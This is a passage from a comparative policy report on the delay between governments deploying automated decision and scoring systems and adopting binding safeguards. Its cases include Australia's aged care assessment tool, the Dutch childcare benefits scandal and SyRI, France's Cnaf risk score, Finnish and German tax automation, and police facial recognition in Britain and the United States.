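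The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) records that the Ombudsman announced an investigation in mid-April. The Ombudsman reported on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with the Royal Commission's recommendations on explanation, review and independent audit. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, eleven months after launch, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outsiders would be able to reproduce its results. The investigation did not measure how often the tool was wrong. Its finding concerns missing safeguards, so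 it counts as T2.

### What Parliament enacted on aged care

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, although the Labor government voted against it. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would give assessors back their discretion, require clearer decision notices and allow backdated reassessment for people assessed since 1 November 2025. The same day the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a narrower remedy. Delegates could refer cases to the department head, who could exercise discretion for what Rae expected to be a small number of people (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Rae had claimed that the Senate's bill would cost $6 billion to $11 billion, a figure Egan called unsubstantiated.

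The override bill had passed only the Senate, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Aged Care Sector Reforms* (2026). Aged Care Insite reported that Labor moved to shut down debate in the House and the bill stalled. A less detailed MinterEllison summary, *Aged Care Reform* (Eden, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), lists the bill's "passage", which reads as though it had become law.

A different aged care bill did become law. The government introduced it on 1 July, chiefly to create a commissioner for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander aged care. It was still before the House in August, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Interim Commissioner Update* (2026), and passed Parliament on 15 October, according to Xinhua's *Australian gov't to establish first dedicated commissioner for Indigenous aged care* (2026). The Act does not appear to include the override. MinterEllison's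 list of the bill's main measures covers provider refunds and unreasonable prices and does not mention the tool, although Parliament may have amended the bill before October.

Whatever the Act's final text, assessors had no general power to override the tool afterwards. Eleven days after the vote, the Ombudsman found that the law gave them no authority to replace the tool's decisions and recommended legislation to change that. The department only "noted" the recommendation. In late November a Senate committee again called for a legislated override, according to a brief account, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The government expects its own review route, for exceptional circumstances, to open in January 2027. Public accounts do not make clear whether that route is based on statute or departmental procedure, which will determine whether it can count as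 a binding safeguard.

### Wider automation in disability and welfare

While it was promising a framework, the government also proposed letting computers make more decisions. A 2026 bill to amend the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities, would allow computer systems to make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, the bill's explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. This nearly reverses the principle the Administrative Review Council set out in 2004. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, argued that the bill needed much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review.

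This was still a bill in July 2026. Enacting it would not shorten the wait for binding safeguards in any area, and could lengthen it in disability services by bringing new systems into use before the general framework exists.

Agencies can also fail to update automated systems when the law changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines a system that penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. Parliament had changed the law on cancelling payments, but the employment department did not update its policies and processes to match. The system cancelled the payments of 45 job seekers before the department paused such decisions in September 2024.

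### The two cases by date

The Ombudsman's report gives a firm date for T2, the official finding on the aged care tool, but the first such finding may have come some months earlier. *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*, a statement by opposition MP Andrew Wallace after the July vote, mentions that the Inspector-General of Aged Care had already criticised the lack of human oversight.

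The privacy duty was also adopted before the tool launched. If that duty counts as the safeguard, the parts of the lag are 0, 359, −685 and 730 days, which add up to 404 days, ending on 10 December 2026. If only human review counts, which is the safeguard people were asking for, the case remains open. The choice makes no difference at the cut-off because neither safeguard applied by then.

| Date | Robodebt | Integrated Assessment Tool |
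|---|---|---|
| T0, first live use | 2015 (pilot); 2016 (national) | 1 November 2025 |
| T1, disclosure | About December 2016 | 1 November 2025 at the latest |
| T2, official finding | April 2017 | 26 October 2026 at the latest |
| T3, adoption | None before the scheme ended | 10 December 2024 (privacy policies only); no general override |
| T4, application | None before the scheme ended in November 2019 | None by 6 December 2026; privacy duty starts 10 December 2026 |
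| T5, compliance | None | None |
| Headline lag | At least 3.9 years, right-censored | At least 400 days (1.1 years), right-censored |

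## How long did safeguards take in European tax and benefits offices?

The wait for binding safeguards ranged from zero to more than 15 years. Germany wrote rules for fully automated tax assessments before its tax offices issued any. France has scored families who receive benefits since about 2010, and in 2026 litigants were still disputing in court whether any rule on automated decisions covers the scores. Finland took at least four years to adopt safeguards, and the Netherlands abandoned two systems that never had adequate ones.

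EU rules on decisions made "solely" by a machine bound all four countries, but they had limited effect because three of the five systems only picked out files for an official to examine.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays working parents a childcare benefit in monthly advances and settles the amount after the year ends. In 2013 it began using a risk classification model to choose which applications staff should check. The model was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it scored each new one. Staff received the highest-scoring applications without an explanation of their scores. One input was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality.

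Officials, not the model, took away families' money, under a harsh reading of the benefits law. A parent who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill could lose the whole year's benefit, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. When investigators pursued a childminding agency, they also treated all its clients as suspects. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

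A human-review rule like Michigan's would have changed little, because Dutch officials were already examining the files. Testing the model for bias, or telling parents why they were under review, might have exposed the problem years earlier.

On 17 July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported three violations in how the tax office had handled nationality data. The office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but in 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. It had used nationality as an indicator in the risk model until October 2018, and it had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud. The authority called the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the office €2.75 million.

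These findings were based on general data protection principles such as lawfulness and fairness, so they set T2 but not T4. The tax office had stopped using the model in 2020. The case counts as a wait of at least six years without a binding safeguard.

The political consequences were much larger than the legal ones. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Most of the effort since then has gone into compensation. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 people had applied by the end of 2025 and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. About 14,740 of those victims, or about a third, had failed a quick first check and were recognised only after a full assessment.

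### What binds Dutch agencies now

More than five years after the resignation, the Netherlands has no general statute on risk scoring by government. It has instead built tools that agencies may choose to use.

The best known is the discrimination test, designed by a state commission that was set up after the affair. Over four group sessions, staff of a public body look for points in their procedures where people might suffer because of their background. Parliament passed a motion asking all public service providers to use the test. On 19 May 2026 the home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, declined to make it compulsory, according to Dutch News' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026). He argued that the test was too new, that compulsion could weaken its effect, and that some organisations had equivalents. About 40 public bodies had used it in the previous six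 months, and the ministry will spend more than €4.3 million by 2030 encouraging others to do so.

The argument about compulsion has some force, since staff who must hold four meetings can hold them without speaking candidly. The argument that the test is too new is less persuasive, because customs, the city of Arnhem and the student grants agency had piloted it in 2024. Even a compulsory test would probably not count as a binding safeguard here. It covers an agency's procedures in general, and parents could not rely in court on a self-assessment that no outside body enforces.

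The public register of algorithms, which the government opened in 2022, is similarly weak because it has rested on government policy rather than a statute with penalties. That makes it soft law, or at most an internal commitment by ministries. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the national audit office found 433 AI systems in use or already tested across 70 government bodies. Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half and had entered only 5 per cent in the register. The total includes 167 experiments, so the registered share of systems in regular use may have been higher. Still, after two years of voluntary registration, outsiders could not see most of the systems the state was using.

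Meanwhile, other agencies made some of the same mistakes. The student grants agency used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged students from areas with many migrants, and in 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay them. The data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023, but this created no new duties for the agencies. The EU's AI Act will impose new duties, but public authorities have until 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.

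### France's family benefits score

France's Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) heads the 101 local offices that pay family benefits, housing aid and the minimum income to 13.8 million households, covering 32 million people. Every month a statistical model gives each file a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the household has been overpaid. Inspectors use the scores to decide whom to check.

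La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, filed a lawsuit with 14 other groups. Its *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) describes how Cnaf builds the model. Each year investigators examine 10,500 randomly chosen files. For the version developed in 2018, Cnaf separated the files with an overpayment of at least €600 over six months from the rest. It then searched 4,360 variables for those that best distinguished the two groups, and kept 41.

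The method is logistic regression, which predates modern machine learning by decades. The score *p* comes from

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each *x* is a fact about the household and each *b* is a weight that the computer estimates from the sample. The number e^b is the variable's odds ratio. If it is 2, the fact doubles the odds of an overpayment, and if it is below 1, the fact lowers them. Suppose (with invented figures) that a household starts with a score of 0.10, which means odds of 1 to 9. A spouse without work, with an odds ratio of 2, raises the odds to 2 to 9 and the score to 0.18. A grown-up child at home, with an odds ratio of 1.5, then brings the odds to 3 to 9 and the score to 0.25. Nobody in this household has done anything wrong, and the score has more than doubled.

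The model is used to find overpayments, whether or not anyone intended fraud. Poorer households receive more of the benefits that depend on income, work and family circumstances, which need frequent recalculation and so produce more errors than flat payments. Cnaf accepts that, because of how it is built, the model tends to select low-income households more often than better-off ones, although it selects those with no income less often. Cnaf also presents the model as a way to find people who received too little, but because it was trained on overpayments, any underpayment an inspector finds is a by-product.

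In 2012 a Cnaf circular recommended targeting people born outside the European Union. An inquiry at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, heard in 2019–20 that Cnaf had dropped the circular and now relied on a neutral algorithm, which it refused to hand over. The public could therefore know about the system by 2020 at the latest, but could not check whether it was neutral.

La Quadrature du Net asked for the source code in 2022, and the commission that rules on access to official documents concluded that Cnaf had to release the old versions. In March 2023 Cnaf released the code used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to about 2020, with some variables blanked out. It withheld the 2018 version, then in use nationwide. On 15 January 2026, 16 years after the first version, it voluntarily published the code of a replacement that had started that month.

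The 2018 code, the version at issue when the lawsuit began, was still secret in February 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief from that month, records that the association had asked for the code again in January and had received no answer.

The groups asked Cnaf in July 2024 to stop scoring. Cnaf did not reply, and French law treats two months of silence as a refusal. In October the groups challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. The Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, told the court in October 2025 that the scoring was discriminatory. Ten more organisations had joined the case by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

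The length of the lag depends mainly on whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers the score, which Cnaf and the plaintiffs dispute. Cnaf maintains that the software makes no decision because an inspector decides whether to open a check. The plaintiffs rely on the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. They point out that inspectors receive lists ranked by score, and they cite minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, according to which inspectors check the top 1 per cent of files almost exhaustively.

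That is good evidence that the score usually determines who faces a check, while human judgement seems to matter mainly lower down the list. But Article 22 also requires that the decision have legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, and a check is a less obvious harm than a refused loan. The plaintiffs answer that a score without a significant effect on checks could not be necessary and would therefore be unlawful. This argument does not quite work, because a tool can be useful for choosing whom to inspect even if being inspected falls short of the legal threshold.

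If the plaintiffs win on this point, the measured lag shortens to about eight years, because Article 22 has applied since May 2018. Cnaf would have been breaking the rule for a long time after that. A French law of 2016 raises the same difficulty. It requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to an individual decision, but a decision to inspect may not count as one.

The plaintiffs' other main argument is discrimination. They obtained a Cnaf study of all claimants in 2024, which compared the 5 per cent with the highest scores with everybody else. Recipients of the minimum income, housing aid and the benefit for disabled children were among the groups over-represented at the top. Cnaf replied that the study was not reliable for this purpose. La Quadrature du Net calculates that checks prompted by the model reached about 1.9 per cent of households in 2021, presumably nearly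 all of them within that top 5 per cent. The over-representation could differ somewhat among the people checked, but it is unlikely to disappear.

Cnaf has changed the model in response to some of this. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) lists 17 variables for periods before the agency began to pre-fill income declarations and 11 for periods after. The variables still include income, work status and benefits received, but not nationality, gender, address or data on how people use their online accounts. Cnaf also stresses that the model accounts for under 1 per cent of its checks, but most of Cnaf's checks are automatic comparisons of records. The model accounted for about 160,000, or 6.5 per cent, of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out on paper or in person in 2024.

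The other new safeguards are an ethics charter and the committee, which first met in March 2025. Neither is legally binding. In notes of its November 2025 discussion, published by Cnaf, the committee warned of a high risk of litigation over targeting models across Europe and said a debate on random checks would be hard to avoid. Green members of the Assemblée nationale have proposed a ban on selecting people for checks by family situation, income or benefits received.

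The plaintiffs expected a public hearing in spring 2026, and they want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU court, which would lengthen it. Because a judgment could change the coding, this report counts the French wait only up to April 2026, when Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) confirmed that inspectors were using the new model. The count does not restart with the 2026 upgrade because the software still ranks the same households by the risk of the same €600 overpayment.

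### Finland

Finland's Tax Administration went further than the French or the Dutch by letting software make tax decisions. The software applied rules to each return and issued a decision unless the return needed an official's attention. The agency automated the work in stages, so there is no single launch date to count from, but the practice was in place by 2018, when the ombudsman received the complaint that led to the ruling.

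In 2019 the Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, examined a proposal to automate immigration decisions. Its objections applied equally to automated tax decisions. The constitution requires any use of public power to be based in statute, and it makes officials personally answerable for their official acts. If no official makes a decision, it is unclear who is answerable for it. The committee wanted general legislation instead of a separate clause for every agency.

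The Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, applied similar reasoning to the Tax Administration on 20 November 2019. She found that its automated decisions lacked the precise legal basis the constitution requires, and that the law did not specify who was responsible for them. The ombudsman can criticise an agency but cannot order it to switch a system off.

The government proposed a general law in 2022, and parliament adopted it in early 2023. The law took effect on 1 May 2023, about three and a half years after Sakslin's decision. It permits an agency to automate a decision only under these conditions:

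- People must write the decision rules in advance, on the basis of the law. This excludes machine learning.
- Cases that need individual judgement must go to an official.
- The person must learn that the decision was automated, and must be able to have an official reconsider it free of charge unless the agency granted everything they asked for.
- The agency must test and document the process, and name the officials responsible for it.

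These safeguards are the most complete among the five cases. They suit tax assessment, which mostly applies fixed rules to known figures. Many of them would not apply to a score like Cnaf's, because it ranks people for checks and does not decide their cases.

The GDPR makes the Finnish lag harder to date. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions, so it covered the Finnish decisions, which nobody reviewed, from May 2018. It may not cover the French scores in the same way. But Article 22 allows exceptions in national law, and the dispute in Finland was over whether its law contained a valid one. The headline lag ends with the 2023 law because that was the first to set out what tax officials had to do. A stricter coder could end the lag in May 2018 and treat the next five years as non-compliance.

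### Germany

The German parliament changed the tax code before tax offices began issuing assessments with no human involvement. The act modernising tax procedure dates from 18 July 2016 and took effect on 1 January 2017. It allows a tax office to issue, correct or withdraw an assessment entirely by computer unless something in the case gives a reason for an official to handle it. Taxpayers can create such a reason by filling in the field on the electronic return for information that does not fit the standard boxes, and an official must then look at the return.

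Risk management software compares each return with the information the office already holds, such as wage reports from employers, and sends doubtful cases to staff. The act sets four minimum conditions for this software. Tax offices must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full. Officials must examine the cases the software picks out, and they must be able to examine any other case. The authorities must also regularly review whether the software works as intended.

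Random selection is the most useful of these. An office that checks only the returns its software flags never learns what the software misses, and it keeps collecting evidence about the same kinds of taxpayer. Cnaf's 10,500 random files serve a similar purpose, but Cnaf uses them to build its model, whereas German law requires random checks on an ongoing basis.

The safeguards provide little transparency. The act forbids publishing details of the risk software if this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation, so taxpayers usually cannot find out why they were flagged. There is a reasonable case for this, because evaders could use a published threshold to work out how much they can safely claim. But outsiders must then trust auditors and the tax authorities to notice bias.

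The zero lag also applies only to fully automated assessments. German tax offices had used risk filters to guide their staff since the 2000s, and binding safeguards for those filters followed about a decade later, a lag much closer to France's. Tax offices needed separate statutory permission to let a computer issue the legal act itself, but not to use software that only advised officials.

### SyRI

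SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (risk indication system), was a Dutch government tool for finding benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It had a detailed legal basis from the start. Parliament passed an enabling amendment in 2013, and a decree that took effect on 12 September 2014 set out how the system should work.

A group of agencies, such as a city and the tax office, asked the social affairs minister for permission to investigate an area. They could combine 17 categories of data, including work, benefits, housing, debts and education. A separate body merged the files, replaced names with codes and ran them through a risk model. It then restored the identities of the people the model had flagged, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided which of them merited a risk report. A report could lead to an investigation but did not itself cancel a benefit, and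 it stayed on file for up to two years. The agencies used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods, for example in Rotterdam and Haarlem.

The decree required the agencies to justify each project, restricted who could see the data and set dates for deleting it. On a generous reading, these limits were a binding safeguard from SyRI's first day, so its lag was zero, like Germany's.

On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague declared the provisions governing SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system, non-binding in a case brought by civil society groups and two individuals. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, so nobody outside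 could test whether the system worked or whether it singled out people for their income or migrant background. The law did not entitle people to be told that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed, and it did not provide for an independent review before each project. The government did not appeal.

The SyRI ruling came more than five years after the decree. The judges left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, a question the parties in France also dispute. They did not need to answer it, because Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life whether or not an official makes the final decision. General law was the stronger remedy here, as it was for Robodebt, though Robodebt failed under social security law rather than human rights law.

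SyRI shows why the date of a statute is not enough. The statutory limits governed how agencies handled data among themselves, but gave the people in the data no practical way to discover or contest what the system had concluded about them. Germany's tax act also limits what is disclosed about its risk model, but a taxpayer receives an assessment and can object to it, and an official must then consider the objection. A resident whom SyRI flagged might never receive anything. SyRI therefore counts as never having had a sufficient safeguard, and its wait ends with the judgment. The judgment is T2 rather than T4 because it set no standard for later systems. In 2024 parliament passed a law on data sharing between agencies that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

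### The five cases by date

Where only a year is known, the lag is calculated using the date in that year that gives the shortest wait. The exception is SyRI, whose lag is a maximum because it is counted from the decree's start date, the earliest possible launch.

| Date | Dutch childcare model | French benefits score | Finnish tax decisions | German automated assessments | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
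| T0, first live use | 2013 | About 2010 | By 2018 | 2017 | After 12 September 2014 |
| T1, disclosure | July 2020 at the latest | 2020 at the latest | November 2019 at the latest | July 2016, in the statute | September 2014, in the decree |
| T2, official finding | 17 July 2020 | October 2025 at the latest | 20 November 2019 | None | 5 February 2020 |
| T3, adoption | None | None | Early 2023 | 18 July 2016 | 2014, later struck down |
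| T4, application | None before the model ended in 2020 | None established by April 2026 | 1 May 2023 at the earliest | 1 January 2017 | None sufficient |
| T5, compliance | None | None | Not established | Not established | None |
| Headline lag | At least 6 years, right-censored | At least 15.2 years, right-censored | At least 4.3 years, completed | 0 | Up to 5.4 years, right-censored |

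## How long has it taken in policing?

British police first tried live facial recognition in 2015, and by mid-November 2026 the bill meant to govern it had still not reached Parliament. San Francisco, by contrast, banned the technology before its police had acknowledged having it. A German state rewrote its law on police data analysis within five months of losing in court. Two Los Angeles programmes for predicting crime ended before anyone wrote binding rules for them.

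Someone who loses money through a tax or benefits decision usually gets a letter, but people whose faces a police camera has scanned often never find out. Few of them can therefore complain or sue, which matters for how long safeguards take.

### How a live system finds a face

Officers park a van fitted with cameras on a busy street. Software finds each face in the video and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. It compares that template with templates made from watchlist photographs, usually custody photographs of people the police want to find, and scores how similar each pair is. If a score passes a set threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. If there is no match, the software automatically deletes the passer-by's image, according to a court summary that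 barnoldlaw's *Biometrics and automated facial recognition* (2020) reproduces.

The threshold determines the balance between false alerts and missed matches. Suppose (with invented figures) that 100,000 people walk past, 20 of them on the watchlist. The software recognises 90 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. That makes 18 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so over a third of the alerts are wrong even though the software is right about nearly everyone. A higher threshold would remove many of the false alerts but miss more wanted people. A longer watchlist makes each passer-by more likely to resemble somebody on it.

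Useful safeguards therefore have to specify who goes on the watchlist, where the cameras go, what the match threshold is and who tests the software for bias. Rules on decisions made "solely" by a machine do not help, because an officer decides on each stop.

### The spread of live scanning in Britain

Leicestershire Police used facial recognition to scan the crowd at a music festival in June 2015. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* also dates the first trials to that year. London's Metropolitan Police tested the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. South Wales Police began a larger pilot in 2017 and made their first arrest from an alert at the end of May.

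The better start date is 2015, because even in the trials the cameras checked thousands of people who had not volunteered against a list of suspects. British judges have since accepted that scanning a face interferes with privacy even if the software deletes the scan at once. A stricter count could start with that arrest, because the earlier uses were trials.

South Wales Police scanned perhaps 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018. London alone now exceeds that several times over each year:

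| Place and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2025 | 3.5 million | 1,010 | 2.9 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 0.5 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | Almost 0.5 million | 173 | About 3.5 |

The London figures come from SE Londoner, while the Essex figures and the Croydon scans come from Statewatch's *England* (2026). The Croydon pilot mounted its cameras on lampposts instead of vans, and some of its arrests are also counted in the London total for 2025. Statewatch also reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the number in Croydon alone.

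Home secretary Shabana Mahmood told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that around 18 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used the technology in some form. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* had counted 13 the month before. The government is paying for 40 vans on top of the first 10, enough for one per force. Scottish ministers, by contrast, intend to make sure police use is lawful before any deployment starts.

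The police cite arrests to justify expanding facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, over a quarter of them linked to violence against women and girls. In the same year, the system falsely flagged 10 people, none of whom were arrested, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Eight of the 10 were Black. If a third of the people scanned had been Black (a hypothetical share), chance alone would produce eight or more out of 10 about once in 300 tries. Possible explanations include biased software and a watchlist with a large share of Black people, which would give Black passers-by more faces to resemble. Independent testing, unlike arrest totals, can distinguish between the two. Essex Police suspended their cameras in March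 2026 after finding risks of inaccuracy and bias.

### What the Bridges ruling required

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, objected to South Wales Police scanning him with facial recognition cameras while he was shopping in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. The Divisional Court ruled against him in 2019, holding that the cameras were lawful under existing human rights and data protection law (5 Essex Chambers, *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition*, 2020). On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds (*R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, 2020).

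The first was that the rules left officers discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, which the Court of Appeal called "the two critical defects" in the legal framework. The second was that the force had written its data protection assessment on the mistaken assumption that it was not infringing anyone's privacy rights. It had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required. Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges thought the effect on him was slight compared with the benefits.

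None of this required Parliament to act. The judges did not forbid the technology, and a force could fix the main defect by publishing a tighter policy.

It is therefore debatable whether Bridges should count as the safeguard, but the ruling is better read as an official finding. It binds every force in England and Wales, concerns facial recognition specifically, and gives courts a standard to enforce. If it counted as the safeguard, the British lag would have ended after about 4.6 years. But it requires forces to set their own limits, which a chief constable can loosen by publishing a new policy. It also rested on the general right to privacy, which by itself never ends a lag in this count. It was not the first such finding, since the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, had called for a binding statutory code in October 2019.

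Officials responded to Bridges with guidance. Ministers amended the Surveillance Camera Code, issued under a 2012 Act, and the College of Policing published national guidance in 2022. Police must have regard to the Code, and a court can take a breach into account, but a breach alone does not create liability. The commissioner who promotes the Code cannot punish a force that ignores it.

### Did existing law already suffice?

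The police had a reasonable argument that they needed no new law. Officers have common law powers to prevent and detect crime, and must use them within data protection, equality and human rights law. In Bridges their barrister argued for what the Court of Appeal recorded as a "relativist approach", under which the law can be less precise when a practice is less intrusive. A face scan lasts a moment, takes place in public and leaves no record of most people.

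The judges accepted that how precise the rules must be depends on how intrusive the police action is. But they rejected the comparison between scanning and taking a photograph, because scanning captures large numbers of people the police have no interest in and automatically processes their sensitive biometric data. They agreed with the police that no new statute was necessary, since published local policies could supply the missing precision.

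The Met then wrote such a policy. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom police detained in 2024 after the software misidentified him, sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the Met's September 2024 policy still left officers too free to choose when, where and against whom to use the cameras. On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim in *Thompson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (2026). The judges found that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly, Local Government Lawyer reported. They also thought the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of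 facial recognition* that an appeal was to follow.

The courts have held that existing law is enough if the police publish adequate limits on their own scanning. The scanning can therefore be lawful even though the police can rewrite those limits.

The government no longer thinks the existing rules are good enough. In the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), officials described the law as a patchwork that is hard to understand. They worried that it limits public trust and does not give forces enough confidence to use the technology at a much larger scale, though campaigners would not share the second concern. The planned statute is therefore meant to allow use of the technology as well as restrict it.

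### The Police Reform Bill

Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, promised a law in July 2025, nearly five years after Bridges. A public consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. On 13 May the government announced a Police Reform Bill, and *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes its planned contents. The bill covers facial recognition, but it would also create a national police service, merge forces and abolish elected police commissioners. A dispute over any of those could delay the safeguards.

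In July Lord Foster, who chairs the Lords justice committee, asked Mahmood why it was "all taking so long" and why she had allowed fixed cameras in the meantime. According to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*, she answered that a legal basis already existed and that she wanted a framework that could keep up with the technology. She was offering the pacing problem as a reason to wait, which would be more persuasive if the government had also slowed the purchase of vans.

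The government's response to the consultation came on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out these plans:

- An independent watchdog would advise on standards and check compliance. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.
- Forces could use only technologies that had passed rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex or race.
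- The law would require deployments to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people might be in the area.
- A statutory code of practice would set detailed rules for the police, with a separate code for shops and other businesses.

These measures would meet the definition of a binding safeguard if Parliament enacted them, because the watchdog could go to court. How much they would restrain the police depends on details that do not yet exist. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked which safeguards would go into the Act and which only into the code, how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Twelve rights groups want further limits, including a ban on scanning at protests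 and a requirement that a judge or independent authority approve each deployment.

Biometric Update's July article describes Mahmood as having "introduced" the bill, but Webster wrote on 17 November that he was waiting for it to be laid before Parliament. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry and asked for evidence by 3 February on the government's white paper, an earlier statement of policy (*New inquiry*, 2026).

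Police use of live facial recognition has continued to expand. In January 2026, an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill sought to bar its use at protests subject to police conditions until both Houses had approved a code (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). In May, with no such code in place, the Met used the technology in a protest operation for the first time.

### American bans, and some retreats

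San Francisco's board of supervisors voted on 14 May 2019 to bar city departments from using facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer. Boston did the same in June 2020, although its police said they did not use the technology.

These cities could act early because evidence of harm came from elsewhere. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown that commercial software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in up to 35 per cent of cases, against under 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men. No department in these cities had built its work around the software, so banning it did not mean giving up arrests or savings. Collingridge's dilemma is much weaker when one city can learn from another's experience before buying the software.

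A ban on a system nobody uses has no T0 and therefore no lag. Recording the lag as zero would wrongly imply that people were subject to the system and protected from the first day. Such bans are best counted separately, as preventive rules. Leaving them out would hide a success, since a collection of deployed systems cannot include the ones a law prevented.

San Francisco does not quite fit that category. Wired reported in December 2019 that the city's police had signed a contract in 2017 covering facial recognition software for their mugshot database, and had tested a newer version early in 2019. The lag was about 1.5 years if that software counts as in use, but the ban was preventive if officers never acted on its results. The Washington Post found in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, so compliance is also doubtful.

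Washington State regulated government use of facial recognition rather than banning it, through a law signed on 31 March 2020 that took effect on 1 July 2021. Agencies must publish a report on each system and take public comments before using it, test it under operational conditions, and have trained people review any decision with serious effects. Police generally need a warrant to identify people live or track a person over time. Seattle's police had bought software to search booking photographs by 2014, at least 6.5 years before the law took effect.

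Several places later loosened their rules. Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's express permission from July 2021. A year later, it replaced the ban with a list of permitted uses. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and in 2022 allowed it again for violent crimes. California banned it in police body cameras, though no large force there was using it, and the ban expired at the start of 2023.

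A case reopens if a ban expires and the police then start using the system. It does not reopen if enforceable conditions replace the ban, because a binding safeguard still applies. The data can therefore show a lag as permanently over even though the protection has since weakened, and a single end date does not record that change.

The FBI has run face searches for investigators since 2011, but Congress has not passed a law on police facial recognition. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the bureau for publishing privacy notices late and testing accuracy inadequately. Members of Congress proposed a moratorium in 2020. White House orders issued since 2024 on federal use of AI are binding within the government.

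### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

The police in the German state of Hesse began using hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir, in 2017. It combines records from separate police databases so officers can find links between people, places, vehicles and cases within minutes. The state parliament gave the platform a legal basis in July 2018.

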